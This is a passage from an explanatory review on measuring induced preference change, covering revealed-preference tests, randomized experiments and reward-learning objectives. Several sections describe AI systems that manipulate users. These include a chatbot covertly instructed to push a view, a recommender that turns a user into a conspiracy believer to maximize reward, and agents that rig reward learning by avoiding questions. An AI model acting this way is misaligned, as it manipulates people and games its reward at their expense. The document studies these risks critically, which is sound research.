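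### Why a more flexible model can't settle the matter

Nearly every household can pass a more flexible version of the test, which is a risk for a team that switches to one after its data fail a stricter version. In Crawford's results, all but three of the 2,388 households passed when the test allowed two quarters of habit for tobacco and one for everything else.

Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, proved that some widely used models can fit almost any record of what a person buys, earns and saves, even one that covers her whole life. The only exceptions involve some investment choices under uncertainty. In these models, how a person ranks today's goods may depend on how well she expects to live in the future. Her expected future differs from one period to the next, so the models allow her to prefer coffee to tea in one period and tea to coffee in another.

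The test becomes informative again if her ranking of today's goods does not depend on her future. Kubler also suggests comparing similar people and assuming that they have identical preferences, but that is a bold assumption for an office where half the workers may have always liked coffee. Crawford's test avoids the problem by limiting which past purchases matter and summing satisfaction across periods. An auditor should therefore choose the model before looking at the results, and check that it would reject a reasonable share of random spending on the same budgets.

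Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, compared a model of habit with a model of anticipation, in which people's satisfaction today depends on what they will consume later. They proved that, without further assumptions, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other.

Suppose a worker drinks coffee on Monday and Tuesday. If she has a habit, Monday's coffee changes how much she enjoys Tuesday's. If she anticipates Tuesday's coffee, knowing she will have it changes how much she enjoys Monday's. Both models assign a value to the same pair of drinks and differ only in whether they count it on Tuesday or Monday. If we move that value from Tuesday to Monday and adjust for her patience, a habit model that fits her purchases becomes an anticipation model that fits them equally well.

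If the shopper has a coffee habit, Monday's purchase helped create the preference behind Tuesday's, whereas with anticipation, she already planned to drink coffee on Tuesday and that plan influenced what she bought on Monday. A record may therefore pass only when the model links one period to the next, but an auditor can't conclude from this that earlier purchases changed later preferences.

Crawford and Polisson note that researchers can separate the two by making extra assumptions, for example about the shape of people's satisfaction or about a lasting stock like the one Demuynck and Verriest used. The conclusion then depends on whether those assumptions are true. Data that include the actual beginning or end of a person's consumption could also help. A company might have such data for a new kind of product, but not for coffee.

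### Finding a budget in AI data

Most preference data for AI systems involve no prices or budgets. An annotator simply chooses between chatbot responses, so her choices contradict each other only if they form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People sometimes answer a repeated question differently, as in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, so a team should expect some loops even if nobody's preferences have changed.

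The full test suits products that people pay for per use, including the drinks app. The team must know the total each person could spend and the price of every option, and relative prices must have changed enough for budgets to cross. Personalized prices can invalidate tests based on the order of choices, but they are not a problem for this test if the log records the prices each person faced.

Usage limits are the closest substitute for money. Suppose a chatbot plan includes 60 credits a week. A companion reply uses 1 credit and a tutoring reply uses 2, and the provider later reverses the rates. A user who uses all her credits on 30 tutoring replies before the change and on 30 companion replies after it has contradicted herself, like the worker with her five teas and five coffees. The test works only if the limit binds, because a user who usually has credits left over doesn't have to give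 up one kind of reply to choose the other.

Time can also serve as a budget, with the length of a video or lesson as its price. If someone has exactly an hour on a train, a 20-minute lesson takes the place of two 10-minute videos. At home, she can stay up later when the videos are good, so her total time depends on the preferences the team is trying to measure. Attention is a weaker substitute because it has no natural unit. A team could count the items a person looks at, but an item she scrolls past would then count the same as one she studies closely.

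If a record fails, the team can estimate how much tastes must have changed. In *Prices versus Preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2013) developed a method that finds the smallest change in tastes that would explain a set of purchases, and used it to study how much prices and tastes each contributed to changes in tobacco consumption. The result is a lower bound on the true change, so for the worker who switched from ten teas to ten coffees after the discount, it would be zero however much her taste had really changed.

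## Testing by random assignment and withdrawal

A company that can still run an experiment can expose a random half of its users to an influence, remove it, and see whether the two halves now want different things. It then doesn't have to infer from old purchases what influenced people. Stable taste, drift and careless answers affect both halves alike, so they can't explain an average difference larger than chance would produce.

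### The experiment, step by step

Suppose the drinks company is about to launch its app for several thousand new office workers. Before the launch, it asks each worker to make a few choices between coffee and tea at equal prices. For the next three months, a random half of the workers see discounted coffee at the top of the screen, while the other half, the control group, see every drink at full price in random order. The company then ends the promotion and shows everyone the same menu. After a washout period of a few weeks, it asks the workers to make the same choices again.

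| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measure preferences first | A difference that the groups happened to start with |
| Assign the promotion at random | Stable taste, drift and noise as causes of a later difference |
| End the promotion and clear saved orders | The discount, or a repeat-order button, as the reason for later choices |
| Offer everyone the same options | Differences between the menus |
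| Wait, then measure again | Effects that last only a few days |

If 55% of the promoted group and 50% of the control group choose coffee at the end, the promotion raised the share by 5 points. Because the control group could drink coffee too, this estimate uses the baseline without the product's influence.

To estimate the effect of drinking the coffee, the company needs to know how much the promotion increased coffee drinking. If 70% of the promoted group drank coffee regularly during the three months, compared with 30% of the control group, the promotion changed the behavior of about 40% of workers. Dividing 5 by 0.4 gives an effect of 12.5 points for those workers. This estimate assumes that the promotion made nobody drink less coffee, and that it affected later choices only by getting people to drink it. The second assumption would fail if the promotion made coffee seem like the normal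 choice to workers who never ordered it.

Both numbers are averages, and a small average could hide some workers who came to love coffee and others who got tired of it.

The first measurement may change preferences, since choosing between two drinks can slightly change how much people like them. Both groups answer the same questions, so this alone can't create a difference between them. But a worker who has just said that she prefers tea may resist the discount more than she otherwise would. To check for this, the company can ask the first questions of only half of each group, chosen at random (a Solomon four-group design). If the promotion has the same effect on workers who were asked and workers who weren't, the questions probably did not distort the result.

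Repeating the same questions is risky too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries that gave people different kinds of help with fact-checking and tested them again a week later. The researchers traced all of the apparent lasting effect in the United States to people having seen some of the same claims before. The drinks company's final test could include pairs that workers have not compared before, such as a cappuccino and a green tea.

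Taking the promotion away can also change people's behavior. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes an experiment in which Constança Esteves-Sorenson and a colleague paid people to evaluate cookies. When the pay stopped unexpectedly, people retaliated by doing the evaluations less well. Workers who suddenly lose a discount might likewise avoid coffee out of annoyance, which would hide a real increase in how much they like it. Announcing the end date at the start should reduce this problem.

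### How many people the experiment needs

The company wants a good chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 55%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment would detect a real rise of this size four times in five, and would report a difference only one time in 20 if there were none. If each person makes one final choice, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

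Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. If the company expects a fifth of them to drop out, it should start with 1,950 per group.

| Rise in the share choosing coffee | Rise in the reward model's gap | People per group |
|---|---|---|
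| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 380 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.20 | 1,560 |
| 50% to 53% | 0.12 | 4,350 |

The last row matches the effect that one earlier purchase of cola had on the next in the soft-drink data.

Collecting more choices from each person helps up to a point. Suppose the office is like World 1, where half the workers choose coffee (A) 80% of the time and the rest choose it 20% of the time. With ten final choices from each worker, the company needs about 660 people per group instead of 1,560. With a hundred, it still needs about 570, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which workers happened to land in which group. Measuring choices before the promotion and adjusting for them removes most of that uncertainty. With ten choices before the promotion and ten final choices from each worker, about 185 people per group are enough, provided that tastes are otherwise stable.

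### Comparing reward models across groups

For two drinks, the company can count choices, but that doesn't work for chatbot responses because users rarely see the same pair twice. A reward model can generalize from the pairs people did see, so one option is to train a separate model on each group's final choices and compare how the two models score the same pairs. This is a proposed design that none of the experiments described below used.

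The two models should start from the same weights and use the same training settings. The team should then compare the gaps between options, not the raw scores. In the coffee example, the gap between coffee and tea is 0.20 in the promoted group's model and zero in the control group's. With 1,560 people per group and one choice each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from 0.06 to 0.34.

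Large reward models vary between training runs, even on the same data, and that interval does not account for this variation. To allow for it, the team can randomly reassign people to two artificial groups, retrain the two models, and repeat this many times. If the artificial groups often differ by 0.20 as well, the original difference is not good evidence of an effect. The team has to keep each person's choices together when reshuffling, because ten choices from one worker are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

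A difference in consistency can also look like a difference in taste. Suppose the control group's gaps for three pairs of drinks are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the promoted group's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The promoted workers may rank everything in the same order but choose more carelessly. Including pairs that the promotion should not affect, such as juice and water, helps distinguish carelessness from a change in taste. If the gaps for those pairs have shrunk too, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

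### Finding out what kind of change occurred

A difference between the groups shows that the promotion changed what people choose, but it could reflect any of the changes that Chapman and Gneezy distinguish. One way to tell these changes apart is to ask whether a person would press a magic button that would deliver the outcome without the activity. If she would, Chapman and Gneezy conclude that her taste for the activity itself hasn't changed.

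The button works less well for someone with two reasons. A worker who wants to be alert and also enjoys coffee would press the button and then pour herself a cup. It is more informative to supply the outcome and see what she chooses next. The company can do this by offering tea with as much caffeine as coffee. Other changes to the menu or the office can test the remaining explanations:

| What the company changes | Likely explanation if the promoted group's lead disappears |
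|---|---|
| Offers tea with as much caffeine as coffee | Acquired instrumental behavior |
| Brings either drink to workers' desks at the same price | Habit in the economists' sense, because coffee had become easier to get |
| Moves the choice to a new time and place | Habit in the psychologists' sense, because the old cue is gone |
| Gives the control group a good cup of coffee and the facts that regular drinkers know | Preference discovery |

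If the lead survives all four changes, acquired taste is the best explanation left.

Psychologists often test for habit by removing the value of the outcome. The company could hand out a caffeinated soda when workers arrive, so that a coffee soon afterward adds little alertness. Workers who want only the caffeine should then order less coffee. Those with a habit should keep ordering it, like the cinema-goers with their stale popcorn, but so should those who enjoy the taste. To tell these two groups apart, the company would also need to change the time and place.

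Giving information to the control group is hard because experience teaches people many small things. Chapman and Gneezy note that someone who has been to a gym several times knows where to park, when the pool gets crowded and how long it takes to shower and change. A leaflet could cover all of that, but not what it feels like to swim well. If the control group catches up after one good cup of coffee, the promoted workers probably discovered a liking they already had. If it doesn't, the promoted workers may have acquired the taste, or they may already have had a liking that takes more than one cup to discover.

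Each worker should take part in only one of these tests, since tasting coffee for one could affect the next. The tests are expensive because each one needs new workers. To detect that a test completely removes a 5-point lead, the company has to compare the lead among people who take the test with the lead among people who don't. This requires about 3,120 people in each of four groups, or four times as many as the original experiment.

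### Experiments with displayed ratings

Many recommender systems show a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, next to an item. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether these numbers change the ratings people give. Their earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three such experiments in detail.

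In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some were randomly assigned to see a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw the high prediction before watching gave an average rating of 3.48, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low one (d = 0.71) and 3.22 for those who saw none.

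The number had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode (3.43 against 2.88). It could not have changed how much they enjoyed a show they had already watched, so Adomavicius and colleagues think it affected them as they chose a rating. The displayed number therefore more likely distorted the measurement than created a preference. The effect nearly vanished (d = 0.16) when the researchers described the system as an early version still being tested, which suggests that people were using the number as information and not just repeating it.

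The second experiment used a working recommender system with 197 people. The researchers raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 points, and the two groups' ratings differed by about half a point after allowing for the original predictions. In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers shifted by various amounts. For each point of shift, ratings moved by 0.35 points on average.

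When users' ratings shift toward the predictions they are shown, a recommender system looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a joke 2.5 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 3.5, which is one star too high. If seeing the prediction raises her rating by 0.35, she gives the joke 2.85 stars, and the recorded error falls to 0.65.

Participants gave their ratings right away, while they still remembered the number. To test whether the numbers had changed anyone's preferences, the researchers would have had to ask again weeks later without showing a number, or let people choose between another episode of the sitcom and a different show.

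### What remains after the influence ends

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) illustrates why the length of the washout matters. In its pilot study, 4,423 people used a chatbot. For a randomly chosen group, a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. The other group's model was told to give a balanced account.

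While the instructions were active, the first group's attitudes were 0.17 standard deviations more favorable to social media. About three weeks later, the difference was 0.10, and it was then between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A team that stopped measuring after three weeks would have concluded that more than half of the effect lasts.

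No single washout period is correct. In the earlier example of a coffee habit, the excess shrinks by a quarter each week, so 32% of it remains after four weeks and 10% after eight. But a preference that fades in two months was still induced. The team should therefore measure more than once, starting when the promotion ends. To avoid repeatedly questioning the same people, it can assign each worker a random follow-up date.

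The team also has to decide whether workers can drink coffee during the washout. If they keep drinking it after the promotion ends, each cup may renew the preference. If the company takes coffee away altogether, the team learns how much of the preference lasts once workers stop drinking it, but some may crave coffee simply because they can't have it.

Some studies of AI assistants have measured preferences only right after use. The early experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) found that people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. The researchers acknowledge that this choice may reflect only what people had just done. To look for a more lasting change, they designed a month-long study with OpenAI in which people were randomly assigned to talk to an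 AI every day about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

Kirk and colleagues came close to the full design in their four-week study of AI companions. At the end, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future 5.8 points higher, out of 100, than people with a relationship-avoiding one. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered the same question after a month without the AI. The difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Neither study tested people after both long exposure and a washout. Following the four-week group for another month without the AI would have shown whether a preference built up over four weeks lasts.

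What people say can also differ from what they do. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some people to stop using AI for a while. Two weeks after the break, they still reported using it less. Usage records from 172 of them also showed a drop, but it was too small to rule out chance.

Removing one product doesn't remove every similar influence. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave patients a chatbot whose link expired right after their medical visit. Three to six months later, they saw doctors no more often than other patients but had more diagnostic tests. The researchers suggest that one exposure may have changed what patients ask for, or that patients may have continued to consult other AI tools. An experiment with the drinks app would face the same problem if a café next door began its own coffee promotion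 and only the workers who had acquired the habit noticed it.

The period of exposure can also be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of lessons from industry, cites an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. A large sample does not make up for a short exposure. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that Netflix randomly boosted different kinds of titles for eight groups of about a million users each over five weeks. The researchers wanted to know how viewing shifts between titles when recommendations change. Showing all eight groups the same recommendations afterward could test whether their tastes had shifted too.

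### When the recommender has learned from the experiment

One very large experiment did follow people after withdrawal, and it shows how an effect can last without any change in what people like. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video app that wanted to discourage late-night use. For one week, the app took a random 10% of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., boosted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost stopped for each user once one of these videos had appeared in her feed.

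Luo and colleagues analyzed 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, the opposite of the intended effect. The difference had shrunk to 3.6% eight weeks later. Only 18.5% of the boosted group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on those who saw one because of the boost must have been several times larger.

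One explanation is that users had acquired a taste for watching late at night. Luo and colleagues think instead that users' responses to the celebrity videos gave the recommender system new evidence about what else they might like, and that the system kept using this evidence after the boost ended.

To compare these explanations, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

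The first part depends on the system and the second on the user. After the campaign, the system recommended more videos in categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, and fewer in unrelated ones, such as books. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were shown in nearly every category, but this increase was no greater for categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had become better at picking videos for each person.

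The second part of the evidence is less clear, because people who had simply come to like the app more would also play more of everything. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule this out, although they point out that time spent on live streams, which the boost did not affect, stayed the same. Showing both groups the same randomly chosen videos for a few days after the campaign would have been a more direct test. If the boosted group still watched more, the users would have changed; otherwise, the earlier difference would have come from the feed.

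A drinks company that wants to study its workers' preferences therefore has to end the discount and reset whatever the app learned during the promotion. Otherwise the two groups will see different menus, and the company will mistake the effect of the menus for a difference in taste.

### Contact between groups and dropout

If the promoted workers bring colleagues from the control group along for coffee, the control group's share may rise from 50% to 52%, and the company will measure an effect of 3 points instead of 5. A shared recommender system can also shrink the measured effect, because it applies what it learns from one group to the other. Luo and colleagues think their estimates are too low for this reason, though probably not by much, since only a tenth of users received the boost.

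The company can reduce contact by assigning whole offices to the promotion, but the experiment must then be much larger because people in the same office tend to be alike. With 50 workers per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' choices, each group needs 3.45 times as many people, or about 5,400 workers in 108 offices.

Dropout is a problem when the promotion affects who leaves. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept their old one. The researchers used Lee bounds to check how much this difference could matter. This method removes the extra people from the group that kept more of its members, first in the way that most favors an effect and then in the way that least favors it.

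Suppose 80% of the control group but only 76% of the promoted group finish the drinks experiment. To equalize the rates, the team removes 5% of the control workers who finished (4 of every 80). If everyone removed had chosen coffee, the control group's share choosing coffee falls from 50% to 47.4%. If they had all chosen tea, it rises to 52.6%. The promoted group's share is 55%, so the effect could be anywhere between 2.4 and 7.6 points, even before allowing for chance. The method also assumes that the promotion doesn't make some workers more likely to leave and others less likely.

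### Inducing preferences in order to study them

If an experiment on induced preferences succeeds, it changes what some participants want, which could harm them. For coffee, the harm may be small, although three months of cheap coffee could leave some workers dependent on caffeine. For a companion chatbot or a political feed, the harm could be much greater, and participants may not be able to tell which of their preferences came from the experiment. Explaining the study afterward may not undo the change. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias did not prevent their attitudes from shifting.

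Informed consent is difficult because fully explaining the study can change its result. Workers who know the company is trying to make them like coffee may resist, or say what they think it wants to hear. Hiding the purpose avoids this, but then people can't refuse the influence because they don't know about it, as in the pilot with the hidden instructions about social media. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and ethics approval, gave participants a button to report harm during any conversation, provided educational material each week, and explained the research goals at the end.

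A less intrusive option, which creates no new preference, is to remove an existing influence. The company could end a coffee promotion for a random group of workers and keep it for the rest. But this measures the effect of ending the promotion, not of starting it, and removing an influence doesn't always reverse its effect, as the experiment on X showed. If orders don't change, the promotion may never have affected them, or its effect may have outlasted it.

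If a team does need to create a preference, it can choose one that participants would not mind having. For example, it could put one of two similar teas, chosen at random, at the top of each participant's screen for a year and test whether people come to like that tea more. Hardly anyone would be worse off for preferring one tea to the other. The result might not apply to stronger preferences, such as attachment to a chatbot, where the answer matters more and the experiment is harder to justify.

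## Using the result in reward learning

Suppose the drinks experiment works. The reward model trained on the promoted group scores coffee 0.20 above tea, while the control group's model scores them equally, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The company must then decide which set of scores its app should maximize. Using the promoted group's scores would reward the app for its own influence on workers, but using the control group's scores would leave out what some workers have come to want.

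### A reward function that changes with the person

Standard training assumes a single reward function, so it gives the designer no way to make this decision. In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of reward functions, one for each state a person can be in. A person's state includes anything that affects how she evaluates an outcome, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. An action by the AI system can change the outside world, her state, or both. The designer then has to specify which state's reward function counts.

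The main example concerns Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but one exposure makes him believe them. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views.

| Bob's current state | Score if the system does nothing | Score if it shows him a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | +10 | −100 |
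| Believer | −100 | +100 |

If the system maximizes reward as Bob judges it at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, constant exposure totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 for exposure and 30 for doing nothing, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a believer and keep him one. By his original preferences, the same ten exposures would score −1,000.

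This result depends on adding the scores of two different Bobs as if they were in the same units. One objection is that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a believer, he should have scored the first exposure far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores and the original Bob could lower his again, with nothing in the model to determine where this should stop.

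Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to maximizing reward as judged at each moment, because a click records what a user wants when she clicks. One proposed remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead, which removes some reasons to influence people. With a two-step plan, for example, the system would leave Bob alone. But shorter planning also makes the system ignore later harm from other kinds of influence. Clickbait can win a click now and make users distrust the system later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

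### Scoring by the original preferences

A designer could instead fit the reward model once, at the start, and use it to score everything afterward. The system would then never show Bob a conspiracy theory. But if Bob was already a believer when the designer fitted the model, the system would show him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his original views, it would turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the model every month might not help, since the system would have kept Bob a believer and he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

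A system that relies on someone's initial preferences can also change him in a way that makes him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that judges by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores each later step at −10.

In another of their examples, preferences follow behavior directly. A player in a version of the cooking game Overcooked delivers onions and plates with a robot partner. Let *p* be how much she likes delivering onions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each onion she delivers moves *p* halfway to 1, and each plate cuts it in half. If *p* starts at 0, three onions raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. She earns *p* points for each onion and 1 − *p* for each plate, in addition to the points for finished soups. A soup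 takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can earn up to 3 extra points per soup, while one who loves plates can earn at most 1.

A robot that maximizes her reward at each moment therefore has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and delivers onions. A robot that judges by her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from the onions, in case she comes to like them. Both robots interfere with her behavior to control her preferences.

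### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Becomes a believer | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Becomes a believer | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
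| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in bad preferences as well as good ones |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Left alone | Rules out improving on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |
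| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Left alone | Favors clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

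The last rule permits a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among those policies, it picks one that no other beats by one set of preferences without doing worse by another. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A tutor could pass this test if students would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case, any exposure is worse than inaction by his original preferences, so the rule permits only inaction.

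The comparison assumes that the designer already knows every reward function a person might have and how each action changes that person, so these objectives don't detect induced preferences. It shows that even with this knowledge, none of the eight objectives gives acceptable results in every example.

### Penalizing predicted shifts

A designer who lacks that knowledge can try to estimate it. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what simulated users saw and chose. The network estimated each user's next preferences from her history, and a fixed formula turned these into a prediction of her next choice. To forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone used it, the researchers could swap it in, let the network generate the user's next choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

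They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores for the items users chose. The first used the preferences users had at the time, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The last two scores penalize shifts away from those baseline preferences.

| Recommender trained for long-run engagement | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
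|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| With penalty, trained only on the network's forecasts | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores, as expected, since the recommender had trained on them. The last row is more useful, because a real company would have only forecasts to train on. But the forecasts overestimated how well the recommender without a penalty would do. Its forecast score, based on the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, was +2.05, while its true score was −1.09. The forecasts still ranked the recommenders correctly.

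This method can detect induced preference change in a log only under strong assumptions. The designer must know the formula that links preferences to choices, and the log must come from recommenders that differed enough to show how people respond to each. If every worker saw the same coffee promotion, the log has no information about how tastes would have developed without it, so the network's estimate would be a guess. Random assignment can provide that baseline. The results come only from simulated users.

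The penalty could make the app offer Mara tea even though she now prefers coffee. Her gap between coffee and tea is +1 now and was −2 at the start. Suppose it would be −1 under random recommendations. With equal weights, the sum is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the app offers tea. If each baseline had less than a third of the weight of her current preference, the app would offer coffee. No measurement of Mara can determine these weights. The penalty would also apply if she had simply discovered that she likes coffee.

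### Learning processes that a system can't influence

Penalties discourage a system from changing people, but it may still gain from doing so. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, look for ways of learning a reward that remove the gain. They study an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximize it, and they define two properties:

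- A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change which reward function it should expect to learn, on average.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect.

Suppose the drinks app can ask Mara for her preference either before or after a year of cheap coffee. She picks coffee 12% of the time before and 73% after. The process is therefore riggable, because the app can influence her answer by choosing when to ask.

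Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In one example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent earns a point if white wins a chess game or if black wins, and the agent plays the color the coin assigns. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without swapping the colors. Each reward has a one-half chance whatever the agent chooses, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it can then earn the point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

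Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a small grid, where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a pile of money if banker is correct, and a reward of 1 for reaching a stethoscope if doctor is correct. Each step subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. A second agent uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her, and the researchers treat that answer as correct.

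| What the parents would answer | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | True reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

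In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it can predict. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because the answer would lower its reward. A drinks app could do the same by never asking workers about tea.

The second agent's approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For the drinks app, this would mean maximizing the score each worker would have given if the app had never promoted coffee. The app could still change what Mara wants, perhaps as a side effect, but this would no longer raise its reward.

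This approach does not detect an induced preference. It assumes that the designer can specify the world without the influence and that the system can work out what people would have said in it. A control group can show what people would have said on average, but not what Mara would have said. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, the approach also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable. That brings back the risk of locking in a mistake.

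### Models that let preferences drift

Other researchers accept that preferences change and try to keep the reward model up to date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In the version they revised in May 2025, they multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by

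γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the person made the comparison, and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison loses about half its weight every 14 time steps.

Suppose the drinks log covers 100 weeks. Workers chose coffee 27% of the time in the first 50 weeks and 73% in the last 50, after a promotion began. With equal weights, coffee's share is 50% and the fitted gap is zero. With γ at 0.95, the last 50 weeks carry 93% of the weight, coffee's weighted share is 70%, and the gap is 0.84. The method has moved the score most of the way to the workers' present preference. If the promotion caused the change, the method has moved the score toward an induced preference. A designer who wanted to recover the earlier preference could reverse the weights to favor the oldest data, which would give a gap of −0.84.

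Son and colleagues tested the method on data to which they had added drift. In one test, the opinions in the training data shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method correctly predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for standard methods. It did as well as standard training when there was no drift. Its mathematical guarantee assumes a known limit on the total amount of drift, but nothing about the cause. The method therefore adapts to change without detecting whether a product induced it. Son and colleagues say that they treat present preferences as the most important.

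Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of actions instead of from comparisons. Even when preferences are fixed, many reward functions can produce the same behavior, as the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that a designer can still estimate any quantity that is the same under all the reward functions that fit the behavior. A worker's preference before the promotion is not such a quantity if the log starts with the promotion, because different earlier preferences could have led to the same orders.

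Letting the reward vary makes the ambiguity worse, because it can then arise at every time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by selecting explanations in which the reward changes as few times as possible. For a worker who drank tea until March and coffee afterward, this method would suggest a single change in March, but it would not show whether the promotion, a new colleague or a warm spring caused it.

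Two other methods show how much the conclusion depends on the starting assumption. The algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) keeps updating its estimate to track a reward that jumps between values at unknown times. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, study a software agent whose behavior changes because it is still learning how to earn a fixed reward. Mara's move to coffee would count as a new preference under the first assumption and as preference discovery under the second. Neither method tests its assumption against the other, so choosing a method means assuming which kind of change occurred.

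### Which preferences should count

None of these methods can determine whether to follow the old preference or the new one. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. She made her first request for this situation, which is a reason to honor it. But the later Alice will eat the meal, and she may have learned something since then. Respecting her autonomy could mean obeying either request.

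The later preference should count for less if the assistant produced it. Suppose the assistant had learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health earned higher ratings than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, and if we judged the assistant by her final preferences, we would consider it a success.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should also consider what people want to want. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. A *preference-change preference* is about how preferences form. Someone might be happy to start liking coffee because a friend made her a good cup, but object if she acquired the same taste because an app had secretly rearranged its menu.

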